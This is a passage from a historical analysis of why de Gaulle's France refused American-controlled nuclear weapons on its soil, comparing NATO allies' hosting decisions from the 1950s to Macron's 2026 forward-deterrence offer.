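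The American squadrons in France had no nuclear warheads there, and Christian Herter, the new secretary of state, considered the aircraft useless without them. That spring he asked for permission to bring the warheads in. Michel Debré, the French prime minister, told him that de Gaulle could not agree until the allies had settled three other matters. According to a State Department record, France wanted the three-power organization, support for its view that Algeria was as important to French security as Berlin, and equality in nuclear matters. Herter replied that American law allowed him to share secrets only with a country that had proved it could build a bomb by itself. Eisenhower saw no connection between the French demands and the warheads, but he sympathized with the French and complained about the "senseless limitations" Congress had imposed on him.

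Prime Minister Debré tried to get the Americans what they wanted. Norstad told Eisenhower that Debré had asked de Gaulle for special permission because of the tension over Berlin, and at one point believed he had it, but de Gaulle then changed his mind. When Debré tried again, de Gaulle said he had lost confidence in his own people for trying to soften his position, and wrote to Eisenhower himself. Norstad heard this from de Gaulle's circle, so some of it may be embellished, but the State Department record leaves little doubt that de Gaulle himself was behind the refusal and that his cabinet would have compromised.

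The *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower* of 25 May 1959 is the clearest statement of the French position. De Gaulle regretted that the United States kept its atomic secrets from France, which now had to discover them at great cost, but he objected more to Washington alone deciding whether to use its weapons. He would have accepted this if the two countries had not been allies, but the alliance tied them so closely that any nuclear war, whoever started it, would expose France to immediate destruction. He wrote that France therefore could not entrust "her life or her death to any other state whatsoever".

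He concluded that France had to take part in any decision by its allies to use nuclear weapons. He also concluded that, until the United States and Britain agreed to this, France would not let them store such weapons on its territory or fire them from there unless France had "complete and permanent control" over them.

Control of the weapons in France would not have removed the danger that de Gaulle described, because American bombers based elsewhere could still have started the war. Norstad therefore inferred that de Gaulle really wanted a veto over the whole American bomber force. If so, de Gaulle was using the storage sites mostly to bargain for that veto. France's representative at NATO said much the same on 11 June. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the dispute records that he told the council France would not grant storage rights until it was satisfied about its part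 in worldwide strategic planning.

Dillon advised Eisenhower not to refute de Gaulle or refuse to talk, because either might provoke de Gaulle into something drastic. Eisenhower followed this advice in *Letter From President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle*, calling the subjects highly important and suggesting that the two men discuss them in person.

Meanwhile, Norstad moved the aircraft out of France. He had announced his plan to the council on 11 June, and the United States confirmed it on 8 July. Herter had spoken of seven squadrons in the spring, but the final number was nine, in three wings. Six squadrons would go to Britain and three to West Germany, where they would displace three reconnaissance squadrons to Britain. Norstad wanted to spread the move over about six months to keep the atmosphere calm, and he left caretakers at the airfields, which he regarded as NATO property. Some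 of the fighters were already on alert in Germany by the time he briefed the president.

Sources differ on how many aircraft left. TIME reported at the time that the United States was moving 225 F-100 fighter-bombers from bases at Toul, Étain and Chaumont. Etienne Deschamps gives 200 in *France and NATO*, a short history for a European research archive. Nine squadrons of twenty-five would make 225, so the lower figure may be a round number.

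France lost little protection by refusing. The aircraft were still in Europe, close to their weapons, and would have fought in the same war. France did lose some standing with its allies, although Eisenhower conceded to Norstad that on many of these questions the Americans would behave much like de Gaulle "if the shoe were on the other foot".

### A defence that belongs to the nation

De Gaulle explained the reasoning behind the refusal in a speech to officers that November. "The defence of France must be French," he said, and if France had to fight a war, it had to be France's own war. Steven Ross's *French Defense Policy* (1983) places the speech at the École militaire in Paris, while the archive that reproduces it calls it *Discours de Charles de Gaulle devant l'Ecole militaire de Saint-Cyr* (1959).

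De Gaulle argued that every French regime since the Merovingian kings had grown out of a need for defence, and that invasion had always brought down the regime in power. A government existed to defend the country's independence and territory, he said, and if it handed this task to others, people would soon notice, even in peacetime, that it no longer served its purpose. Generals who were only a link in someone else's chain of command would lose their authority over their own troops. He said the allies might have needed integration when they faced an immediate and unlimited threat, but no longer did. France would coordinate its strategy with theirs and would probably fight at their side.

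De Gaulle said France needed a *force de frappe* with atomic weapons that belonged to France, "whether we make them or buy them". He would apparently have accepted American-made bombs if the United States had sold them outright. He objected to a foreign government holding the key, not to locks themselves. After generals in Algeria attempted a coup in 1961, he had good reason to keep nuclear weapons under tight civilian control, and until 1981 the president was reportedly the only person who held the French codes.

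Herter wrote in a memorandum to Eisenhower that de Gaulle seemed not to have understood how weapons and warfare had changed since 1945. General Jean Valluy, the Frenchman who commanded NATO's forces in Central Europe, told reporters that his headquarters practised integration every day and that the new doctrine did not apply there.

De Gaulle also argued that American policy could change. In a second *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*, of November 1959, he assured Eisenhower that he did not doubt him or the current American government. But France would need many years to build a nuclear force, and nobody could know what American policy would be by then. The United States had stayed out of the First World War until 1917, and it entered the Second after Germany had occupied France for eighteen months. De Gaulle did not blame the Americans for this, since he expected every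 country to follow its own interests. A later president could withdraw both a sincere promise and an American sentry beside a bomb, so neither could remove the doubt.

### Gallois and deterrence by the weak

The French strategic case rested on nuclear weapons, so Herter was wrong to think that the French had ignored them. Pierre Gallois, an air force officer on NATO's staff, did the most to popularize that case. One evening in April 1956, he took about twenty kilos of secret NATO papers to de Gaulle's hotel in Paris and talked strategy with him until two in the morning. Gallois's superior, Norstad, had suggested the briefing.

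Gallois took European doubts about American protection to an extreme, arguing that no government would risk its own existence for an ally. In *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive* (1962), he accepted that the Atlantic pact had worked so far but doubted that it still guaranteed Europe's security after the changes in weapons technology.

He also held that a weak country could deter a strong one. His reasoning comes down to a simple inequality. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* by conquering France, and expects to suffer damage *D* in return with probability *p*. It should hold back if

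*p* × *D* > *G*.

The American arsenal had an enormous *D*, but *p* would be small if a president had to sacrifice American cities. A French force could do much less damage, but France's survival would be at stake, so its threat was easier to believe. The gain from conquering a medium-sized country was also limited. France could therefore deter an attack without matching the Soviet arsenal, as long as it could destroy more than France was worth, which planners took to mean some twenty to forty cities. De Gaulle told his ministers in 1963 that the force would be able to kill as many Russians as there were French, and he said the following year that a country can die only once.

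Some of these ideas were older than Gallois's writings. Admiral Raoul Castex published an article on the subject in October 1945, and Gallois called reading it an epiphany. In *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*, Fried credits Gallois with giving a small independent force its intellectual legitimacy. The American Air & Space Forces Magazine went further in 1964 and called him the force's chief architect. That overlooks the scientists and officials who had been building the bomb since the early 1950s.

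De Gaulle did not consistently follow Gallois's theory, which required France to manage alone. Although he spoke publicly of a purely national defence, he also hoped privately that a French nuclear strike would drag the United States into a war it might otherwise avoid, and he called the French force "the starter". Gallois was among the strongest opponents of this idea. De Gaulle also once said that the bomb was as useful against an abusive protector as against an aggressor.

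### American warheads for French units

France banned American weapons from its soil but not from French forces elsewhere. In July 1961 it signed the standard agreement for cooperation on nuclear training and planning. Kennedy asked Congress to waive the usual sixty-day wait because of the Berlin crisis, in which de Gaulle had taken a firm line. At a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that September, Pastore asked whether the agreement changed France's refusal to store American weapons. It did not, and the negotiators had not discussed the question. Officials told the committee that the agreement was the best they could get for the time being, and that they hoped France would change its mind.

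The agreement had a practical purpose, because French units in West Germany were to use American warheads. Under a 1960 arrangement, the US Army supported French missile units with 100 warheads at six German sites, according to an official army history reproduced on the veterans' website USArmyGermany (*576th US Army Artillery Group*). The Honest John was a short-range battlefield rocket, and the Nike Hercules was an air-defence missile.

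| Site | Weapon | French unit | American custodians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saarlouis | Honest John | 303rd marine artillery group | 16th Missile Detachment |
| Trier | Honest John | 68th artillery regiment | 6th Missile Detachment |
| Villingen | Honest John | Unit of II French Corps | 15th Missile Detachment |
| Radolfzell | Honest John | 302nd artillery group | 9th Missile Detachment |
| Böttingen | Nike Hercules | Air force squadron 1/520 | 357th Artillery Detachment |
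| Inneringen | Nike Hercules | Air force squadron 3/520 | Probably the 357th |

*French Army Air Defense Missiles* (Dessornes, 2007), a veteran's account of the Nike and Hawk units, adds that French F-100s at Bremgarten carried American bombs before 1964. The first Nike site did not receive nuclear warheads until March 1964, so the 100 warheads evidently did not all arrive in 1960.

The United States kept custody of the nuclear missiles, as it did with any other ally, and about 150 Americans lived at each French Nike launch site to look after them. Dessornes doubts that de Gaulle would have supported this arrangement and infers that France decided on it before he returned to power. The plan may well have been older, but the agreement dates from 1960, and de Gaulle confirmed what his predecessors had authorized.

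De Gaulle accepted American control over nuclear weapons for his soldiers in Germany but refused it in France. Perhaps territory mattered more to him than weapons. France was also still some years from having usable nuclear weapons of its own, and without the American ones its troops would have faced the Soviet army with only conventional arms. A government could evidently refuse a foreign lock at home but accept one abroad while it built its own weapons.

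The arrangement ended when France withdrew these forces from NATO's command in 1966. The Americans had prepared a plan called FAST DRAW to either remove the warheads or leave them at the sites without support. On 30 June the American ambassador notified the French government, and the commander in Europe ordered the warheads out. American soldiers began removing them the next day, with full help from the French units, and finished by 5 July. The reprinted history gives no year for these dates, but a clerk at the group's headquarters in Karlsruhe remembered the group breaking up in August 1966. French ground forces then had no tactical nuclear weapons until France built its own in the 1970s.

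### Leaving the integrated command

De Gaulle began loosening France's military ties to NATO in 1959. In 1963 he withdrew France's Atlantic and Channel fleets from NATO command and turned down an American offer of Polaris missiles. By 1966 France had almost completed a force of 36 Mirage IV bombers armed with French bombs.

On 7 March 1966, de Gaulle wrote to President Johnson that he wanted to change the form of the alliance "without altering its basis" (*Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, 1966). In NATO's translation of the same letter, de Gaulle (1966) promised that France would still fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression. But he said that conditions had changed since 1949, and that France meant to recover full sovereignty over its territory, which the permanent presence of allied forces impaired. France would leave the integrated commands and stop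 placing its forces at NATO's disposal, according to Prospect's *The way we were*.

The government defended the decision in the National Assembly on 14 April, in a speech that Fordham University's *France's View of the Atlantic Alliance and NATO, 1966* (1966) reproduces in English. The speaker admitted that NATO had not stopped France from fighting in Indochina and Algeria. He was less sure about Suez, where France had neither consulted nor warned the Americans and their reaction was "swift" and "effective". But France worried less about its freedom to act than about being drawn into another country's war. Its officers and headquarters were so entangled with those of a much stronger partner that it might end up in an American war in Asia. He also said that integration did not particularly constrain the United States, Britain or Canada, because the headquarters and bases were on the European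 continent.

Johnson replied that Allied forces were in France at French invitation, and that he had always seen their presence as a "wise and far-seeing exercise of French sovereignty". Theatrum Belli's *Le Général de Gaulle retire la France du commandement intégré de l'OTAN* reprints the letter. In Johnson's view, a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to a constraint, provided that it can later withdraw. France answered in the speech of 14 April that a state might accept such a constraint in a crisis or a war but could not treat it as normal for decades. Both positions are coherent, but France's own departure supports Johnson's, since the United States did not try to stop it by force.

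Some American officials had wanted a harsher reply. John Leddy, who handled European affairs, recalled a draft intended to turn Western Europeans, and perhaps the French, against de Gaulle. *France and NATO* (Vaïsse, 2009) describes the letter Johnson sent as much more moderate. The letter left a place open for France whenever it chose to return.

France withdrew only partly from NATO. It took its land and air forces in Germany out of NATO's command and made the American and Canadian forces in France leave, along with their families. NATO's supreme headquarters moved to Belgium. But France remained a party to the treaty and a member of NATO. In August 1967 General Charles Ailleret, the French chief of staff, and General Lemnitzer agreed how French and allied troops would cooperate in a war, with the French strictly under national command. A second agreement, between Generals Valentin and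 Ferber in July 1974, extended this from one French corps to the whole First Army. French and NATO commanders later discussed how they might coordinate the launch of tactical nuclear weapons.

De Gaulle also gave up influence. He had opposed flexible response because he thought a Soviet attack should meet immediate nuclear retaliation, and NATO adopted the doctrine more easily without France there to object. Vaïsse concludes that the crisis strengthened the alliance and American leadership within it. Even so, no French president reversed the decision until 2009. François Mitterrand voted to censure the government over it in 1966 but kept to it as president.

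### Secret American help

In 1959 de Gaulle complained that the United States would not share its nuclear secrets. Three presidents refused to cooperate with France on weapons, but Richard Nixon's administration secretly helped France develop more advanced ones in the 1970s, according to AFP's *US secretly helped French nuclear program* (2011), a news report on declassified American papers. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's senior adviser, wanted to make the French "drool" and believe that they could compete with Britain, which he hoped would weaken efforts at European unity.

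The American help shows that France did not do everything by itself, despite its reputation. It was still consistent with de Gaulle's case, because he had always been willing to take American technology, and an American who advised on the design of a French warhead could not afterwards prevent France from firing it. Britain had similarly long relied on the United States for equipment while keeping its own authority to use the weapons. De Gaulle thought even the British arrangement too dependent, and after he failed to get acceptable terms, he made national production part of the doctrine.

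### Objections to the French force

Many French politicians thought the force cost too much for what it could do. TIME's *Trouble on Mount Olympus* reported that when parliament received the first programme in 1960, members of the finance and defence committees complained that such a small force would never give France parity with the superpowers. Under Gallois's theory, France did not need parity. But he had more trouble saying what France should do if the enemy destroyed its few dozen bombers on the ground, a problem that eased only when the first missile submarine went on patrol in 1972.

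Whether France would ever use the force was a harder question. If a French president destroyed twenty Soviet cities, the Soviet Union could destroy France completely. French strategists accepted this risk, though some hoped that Moscow would hold back because it would not want to destroy the country it was fighting to win. The French threat was believable if Soviet missiles were already on their way to Paris, but much less so if Soviet tanks had only crossed the border. Even in private, de Gaulle avoided promising to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. The French doubted that an American president would sacrifice his own country to defend Europe, but their own strategy required a French president to threaten a strike that could lead to France's destruction. A threatened country has more reason than its ally to carry out such a threat, but *p* is still well below one.

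France could do without American warheads partly because its neighbour, West Germany, accepted them. Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice-president, accused de Gaulle of wanting "total protection without total participation". According to an article from the period on the New Statesman's website (2021), he had a point. West Germany lay between France and the Soviet army, and the American, British and German divisions there would have fought for their own reasons, shielding France whether or not it belonged to the integrated command. The French government more or less conceded this in April 1966, when it described Germany as a "very special and very understandable case".

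The French replied that their bomb protected their neighbours as well. Soviet planners, they argued, would have to worry about a decision in Paris as well as one in Washington, and could not be sure of stopping a war before it went nuclear. In 1974 the allies formally agreed that the French and British forces strengthened NATO's deterrence. The French contribution was real, though modest beside that of the American forces in Germany, but France could have made it from inside the integrated command, as Britain did.

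René Pleven opposed the exit on different grounds. As defence minister in 1954, he had told parliament that France should begin to think about having nuclear weapons. In the *Address given by René Pleven to the French National Assembly* (1966), he called the government's treatment of its allies "detestable" and said it had given the Soviet Union a present "fit for a king" by expelling American troops without asking for anything in return. His record shows that one could want a French bomb and still want the Americans to stay.

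### France offers its own weapons in 2026

France is now asking its allies to consider an arrangement much like the one it rejected. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which French nuclear aircraft may deploy temporarily to allied countries. France alone will still decide whether the aircraft use their weapons.

A country that receives French aircraft will be in roughly de Gaulle's position in 1959, when France hosted nine American squadrons. Those squadrons are a closer precedent than today's nuclear sharing, in which a host can at least ground its own pilots. De Gaulle would have had no such power, because both the aircraft and the crews were American. A country hosting French aircraft can decline the visit or end it, but it cannot decide how the weapons are used. By the standard of de Gaulle's letter to Eisenhower, it would be entrusting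 its life or death to another state.

The French offer is temporary, unlike the American one. De Gaulle refused a permanent stockpile, and the French government later objected most to hosting foreign forces for decades. By that reasoning, visiting aircraft impair sovereignty less. They also reassure the host less, because France can withdraw them within hours and has no large garrison there whose fate would compel a French president to act.

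Gallois would have found the policy hard to defend, because he did not believe that any country would risk nuclear destruction for another. De Gaulle left his successors a partial answer. He told Kennedy that the Rhine was narrower than the Atlantic, and in 1964 he secretly instructed his commanders to consider France threatened as soon as an enemy entered West Germany or the Low Countries. France would share its neighbours' fate in a way that the United States might not. This argument is fairly strong for Germany and Belgium, but weaker for more distant countries such as Estonia.

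The allies that have joined talks on the French offer, including Poland, still look to the United States for protection, but they seem to regard French weapons as insurance against American withdrawal. De Gaulle would have recognized the worry, although his own remedy was a bomb that no other government could withhold.

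## Comparing the countries that accepted with those that refused

A good explanation of why some allies accepted American-controlled weapons should also explain why others in similar positions refused. Eight NATO members made fairly clear choices in the 1950s and 1960s:

| Country | Exposure to attack | Own nuclear programme | Legal limits | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | On the front line | None; joined the French project of 1957–58 | Promise of 1954 not to make nuclear weapons | Most kinds of American weapon | Nothing, but resisted a permanent renunciation |
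| Italy | Close to the front | None; joined the same project | Peace treaty of 1947 barred atomic weapons | Jupiters, bombs, battlefield weapons | Nothing, but asked for a veto |
| Turkey | Soviet land border | None | None before the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Jupiters, bombs, battlefield weapons | Nothing |
| Britain | In range of Soviet bombers and missiles | Tested a bomb in 1952 | None | American bombs, Thor, missile submarines; Polaris missiles for its own force | To give up the last word over its own force |
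| France | Behind West Germany | Tested a bomb in 1960 | None | American warheads for French units in Germany | American-controlled weapons in France; Polaris |
| Canada | On the bomber route to the United States | None | None before the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Warheads from 1963 | Warheads until 1963 |
| Norway | Soviet land border | Research reactors only | Its own ban on peacetime storage | NATO membership and planning | Peacetime storage; intermediate-range missiles |
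| Denmark | At the exit from the Baltic | None | Its own policy against storage | Nuclear-capable missiles; American warheads in Greenland | Peacetime storage in Denmark itself |

Neither the danger a country faced nor whether it had its own bomb predicts whether it accepted American nuclear weapons. Turkey and Norway were the only members with a land border with the Soviet Union, yet Turkey took almost everything the United States offered and Norway took no warheads. Britain and France both had their own bombs, but Britain hosted American weapons and France refused.

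Norway and Denmark turned down American warheads and did not want their own. The cost of a national bomb explains little about these choices. SIPRI's *Nordic nuclear non-proliferation policies* counts both among the countries that could probably have developed nuclear weapons.

### Norway and Denmark

Norway raised no objection in 1954 when NATO decided to station tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe, according to Ørvik's *Norway Deterrence versus Nonprovocation*. It objected only to having them in Norway. In Paris in December 1957, Prime Minister Einar Gerhardsen told the other heads of government that Norway would accept neither nuclear stocks nor intermediate-range missiles, which could have reached important parts of the Soviet Union from Norwegian soil. After about four years of debate, the government stated in a white paper that it would allow no nuclear warheads in Norway in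 peacetime.

H. C. Hansen, the Danish prime minister, refused in the same month, but only "under the present circumstances". *Den størst mulige fleksibilitet*, a study of Danish nuclear policy from 1956 to 1960, finds that Danish leaders sometimes took a surprisingly favourable view of nuclear weapons and expected that they would eventually have to change their position. Denmark acquired missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and built storage for the warheads it had declined.

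Hansen also made a secret exception to Denmark's public refusal to host nuclear weapons, for Greenland, which was Danish territory. In November 1957 the Americans asked whether Denmark wanted to know if they brought "munition of a special kind" there. Hansen replied that he had no comment. The Americans took this as permission and kept about fifty warheads in Greenland from 1958 to 1965, according to fred.dk's *No nuclear arms on Danish soil*, an account by Danish peace campaigners.

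The Danish and Norwegian governments both had to consider voters who disliked nuclear weapons. Pejstrup (2025) describes Danish policy as a balance between that sentiment and the country's commitments to NATO. Moscow had also warned both governments in 1957 against accepting nuclear bases. Officials later spoke of a "Nordic balance", in which Norwegian and Danish restraint gave the Soviet Union less reason to put pressure on neutral Finland and Sweden. A British minister still explained the two bans this way in 1981 (Hansard, 1981). Because Norway's ban covered only peacetime, the government could threaten to lift it if the Soviet Union became more aggressive, which gave Norway some leverage that it would have lost by accepting the weapons.

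An ally did not need to host nuclear weapons to be protected. The treaty still covered both countries, American forces still planned to defend them, and the Soviet Union never attacked them.

Defenders of the protection argument can reply that Norway and Denmark could refuse the weapons because other allies hosted them. If deterrence required weapons in at least *k* European countries, one country's decision would matter only if exactly *k* − 1 others had agreed. West Germany, with most of the front line and most of the American troops, was close to indispensable. Norway was not, so it could leave the risk and the unpopularity to others. *NATO Nuclear Burden-Sharing Post-Crimea* (Bell, 2021) similarly treats deterrence as a public good, which means that NATO cannot exclude an ally from it and protecting one ally does not reduce the protection of another.

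This reply is probably right about Norway, but it makes it harder to explain why Belgium and the Netherlands accepted. They were no more indispensable than Norway, and if all they wanted was protection, they should have left hosting to the Germans too. They must have expected some benefit that non-hosts did not get, such as influence, or had weaker reasons to refuse. The reply also depends on stationed weapons adding to deterrence, but Fuhrmann and Sechser found no such effect.

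### Britain's bargain of 1958

Britain and France make a closer comparison. Both were former great powers losing their empires, both had bomb programmes, and the United States had forced both to end their military intervention at Suez. Betts thinks they built their own nuclear forces primarily because they still saw themselves as great powers, whatever the Americans did. But Britain went on hosting American weapons, and in July 1958 the United States resumed the nuclear cooperation with Britain that Congress had cut off in 1946.

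The new law suited Britain better than France. It let the president transfer non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons to an ally only if that ally had made "substantial progress" in developing such weapons (U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-479*). Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. On 3 July 1958, the day after the law took effect, Eisenhower (1958) noted that Britain had met the condition. France did not test its first atomic bomb until nineteen months later.

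Two days later Dulles met de Gaulle in Paris. He argued that threatened countries should not have to fear that their safety depended solely on strategic weapons that another country controlled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He therefore wanted to put American weapons closer to the allies. De Gaulle had much the same concern, but said he would insist on French control over all nuclear weapons in France, including any in the NATO stockpile, as an American diplomat recalled that evening in another *Memorandum of Conversation*.

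After France tested a nuclear weapon in February 1960, the Atomic Energy Act was a weaker excuse for withholding American help. Kennedy first said publicly that France qualified as a nuclear power under the Act in August 1963, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Before then, his advisers argued over whether helping France was wise.

The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of Meeting* for 16 April 1962 records both sides of the debate over aiding France's nuclear programme. McNamara expected France to have an effective force of aircraft armed with fission bombs by 1965, and thermonuclear missiles by 1970, whether or not the Americans helped. He thought aid might persuade France to strengthen its conventional forces, help pay for American troops and cooperate on NATO's nuclear guidelines. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, replied that cost was the one great barrier to the spread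 of nuclear weapons. If Washington helped France, other countries would demand help when their own programmes became too expensive. Rusk also said France did not deserve the trust the Americans gave Britain, but he called the renewed sharing with Britain a mistake too. Kennedy left the policy unchanged because he thought money was the only thing he could be sure of getting from the French.

Britain's better treatment therefore came partly from timing. Britain already met the law's condition in 1958, when Eisenhower wanted to share more with allies. France did not test a bomb until February 1960, less than a year before Kennedy took office, and Kennedy's government was more concerned with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Trust also mattered, and it depended on how both France and the United States behaved. France would not host American weapons while Washington treated it as a junior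 partner, and that refusal gave Washington less reason to treat France as an equal.

### Nassau and the offer to France

By 1962 Britain needed a new way to deliver its warheads, because Soviet air defences threatened its bombers. In 1960 Eisenhower had promised Britain Skybolt, a long-range missile that the bombers could launch from a safer distance. At about the same time, Macmillan had agreed to host American missile submarines in Scotland. Kennedy later decided to cancel Skybolt because it was late and over budget, and the British feared losing their nuclear force.

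The American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* sets out what Kennedy and Macmillan agreed when they met at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December 1962. Kennedy offered to split the remaining development costs of Skybolt equally, then offered a different air-launched missile, the Hound Dog. Macmillan declined both and asked for Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire from under water. The United States would sell Britain the missiles without warheads, and Britain would build the submarines and warheads. Britain would assign this force to NATO, which would choose its targets, and the United States would contribute forces at least as large. The two governments would also work towards a multilateral NATO force.

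Macmillan obtained one exception. The submarines would serve the alliance except where the British government "may decide that supreme national interests are at stake".

The Spectator (1962) saw a contradiction in this. If the Americans judged when supreme interests were at stake, Britain had given up its independent deterrent. If the British did, assigning the submarines to NATO did little to reduce the number of national forces. The wording supports the second reading, because it leaves the decision to the British government. The hardware supports it too, because British crews would fire British warheads and no American would hold a key or a code. Britain would have positive control, and the United States could not immediately block a launch. The United States could stop supplying missiles and support, but disabling the force that way would take much longer.

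Kennedy offered France Polaris on similar terms. On 29 December he explained the offer to Hervé Alphand, the French ambassador, over lunch on his yacht. According to Alphand (1962), *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville*, Kennedy said that Britain and France could each decide alone to use the missiles if their paramount interests were threatened. Their crews would then follow only national orders and would not need foreign radio systems. He gave the example of another Suez, in which the Soviet Union threatened France with missiles over an action that did not directly affect the United States. In that case, he said, France could use Polaris against Moscow or Kiev.

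Kennedy did not know who would command the multilateral force or decide to fire its weapons. He wanted it mainly to discourage the Germans from seeking their own nuclear weapons, by giving Europeans the impression that they had a say in firing the force's weapons. Alphand doubted that this would work.

When a reporter told de Gaulle at his new year reception that Kennedy was offering him the missiles, he replied, "Are you really sure?" (Time's *France*). He gave his full answer at a press conference on 14 January 1963, which *Political union of Europe* (von Merkatz, 1964) reprints in English. He also made clear there that he did not think Britain was ready to join the Common Market.

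De Gaulle objected first that the missiles were useless to France, which had neither submarines to launch them nor thermonuclear warheads to put on them. He said that by the time France had both, it would probably have its own missiles. He also refused on principle to place French weapons in a force under foreign command. Even if France had the right to take them back in an emergency, he asked how it could do so in "the unparalleled moments of nuclear apocalypse". He argued that French weapons in the multilateral force would be bound to so many outside systems and constraints that pulling them out might paralyse them just when France needed them.

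De Gaulle's technical objection was strong, because Kennedy had admitted to Alphand that nobody could say when French industry would produce a suitable warhead. The same missile was much more useful to Britain, which already had thermonuclear weapons and American help with designs. The objection about command was weaker, because Alphand had already reported Kennedy's assurance that French submarines could operate on their own. But de Gaulle had reason to distrust this assurance while Kennedy could not explain how the larger multilateral force would work. That force failed and Britain kept its own chain of command, so the British terms turned out better than de Gaulle had predicted.

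Britain also made de Gaulle an offer. *France was offered deal on Polaris to remove EEC veto* (Macintyre, 1994) reports that on 2 January the government authorized its ambassador to say that it would consider nuclear cooperation with France, in the hope of getting into the Common Market. But Britain was not free to share everything it had. De Gaulle had earlier hinted that he wanted British missile technology, and Macmillan replied that he would have to discuss it with Kennedy, according to Time's *The Allies After Nassau*. The reply must have confirmed de Gaulle's view that Britain had given up some of its independence in exchange for American help.

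### Would an earlier offer have worked?

France would have been most likely to accept an offer made before June 1958. The governments of the Fourth Republic wanted American warheads as well as a French bomb, and would probably have let the warheads into France in exchange for help with the bomb. De Gaulle would then have had to expel the weapons rather than decline them. He might have waited until 1966, when he ordered every American soldier out of France, but he would hardly have let the warheads stay after that.

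Once de Gaulle was in power, technical help alone was unlikely to satisfy France. Pierre de Leusse, France's representative at NATO, told his American colleague that the key was for France to take part in decisions to use atomic weapons. He stressed that France was not asking for manufacturing secrets (*Memorandum of Conversation*, from the Office of the Historian). Even Britain had only a promise of consultation on the use of the main American arsenal, and de Gaulle would probably not have settled for that.

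Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, was also convinced by December 1963 that no conceivable atomic offer would now change French policy in any important way (Bohlen, in *Memorandum From the Ambassador to France (Bohlen) to Secretary of State Rusk*). He expressly left open what an early agreement to share secrets might have done. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, according to the archive's summary of Ball (1963), *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*. Ball was a less neutral judge, because he had already argued in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* that helping France would anger the Soviet Union, encourage China to demand the same from Moscow and cause trouble with West Germany.

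Later American aid to France provides a partial test. Nixon decided to help the French missile programme in February 1970, after meeting de Gaulle's successor, Georges Pompidou. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* reports that Washington at first asked for nothing specific in return, and that the French credited the aid with saving them time and money. France took the help but kept sole control of its weapons and stayed out of the integrated command. By then, however, it had a working force and less need to make concessions. Still, the episode suggests that an earlier offer to de Gaulle would have given France a better force sooner, without bringing American-controlled warheads to French soil.

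### Why six allies joined the aircraft mission and five did not

Bell's dissertation is the most systematic comparison of allies that take part in nuclear sharing with allies that do not. Bell was the US defense secretary's senior civilian representative in Europe from 2010 to 2017, which gave him unusual access to the officials he interviewed. He studied decisions eleven countries made between 2014 and 2021 about aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs. He left out Britain and France because they have their own nuclear weapons. He also left out allies without suitable fighters and the newer members where NATO had told Russia it did not intend to put nuclear weapons.

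Bell traced each country's decision through interviews and documents, then scored five considerations from 0 to 1. Extra cost and domestic opposition to nuclear weapons count against taking part. The Russian threat, the country's alignment and how much it values its rank in NATO count in favour. Alignment scores high if a country balances its dependence on the United States with a strong role in the European Union, and low if it relies more on direct ties to Washington.

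| Ally | Takes part | Extra cost | Opposition | Threat | Alignment | Rank | For minus against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +2.00 |
| Netherlands | Yes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.75 |
| Greece | Yes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.50 |
| Italy | Yes | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.50 |
| Belgium | Yes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +1.25 |
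| Germany | Yes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| Denmark | No | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Norway | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| Portugal | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Spain | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Canada | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −1.75 |

The totals match every country's choice. Participation correlates most strongly with rank (0.94) and only weakly with the Russian threat (0.29). Bell also found no sign that the United States or NATO had pressed allies to take part, except for Germany, whose withdrawal might have led others to withdraw. Most of the senior American officials he interviewed apparently could not say which allies were in the mission.

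Countries outside the nuclear mission had other ways to gain standing in NATO. Canada shares an air defence command with the United States, Portugal hosts a NATO headquarters, and Norway and Denmark contribute in the Arctic and to other NATO operations. Spain made staying non-nuclear a condition of joining the alliance. Turkey, however, sees the nuclear mission as proof of its commitment and would not accept a lower status in it than Greece has.

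The fit is less impressive than it looks, partly because Bell assigned the scores himself, knowing which countries took part. Two of the five considerations, cost and rank, are also partly results of taking part. Turkey's extra cost is low because it reportedly already has the facilities, and its score for rank is based on the value it places on the mission. Without cost and rank, the other three scores still put five participants above zero, Germany at exactly zero, and all five non-participants below zero. But this depends on Spain's score for alignment, which is oddly low given that Bell writes that Spain looks principally to Europe. Bell describes his statistical check as qualitative comparative analysis, but it is a set of simple correlations among eleven cases.

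Bell's finding that threat matters little applies to a period when most of these countries did not expect Russia to attack them and were deciding whether to stay in a mission that they or their predecessors had joined decades earlier. The study is therefore good evidence that rank and influence help keep hosts in nuclear sharing, but weaker evidence about why they agreed to it in the 1950s.

### How hosting ends

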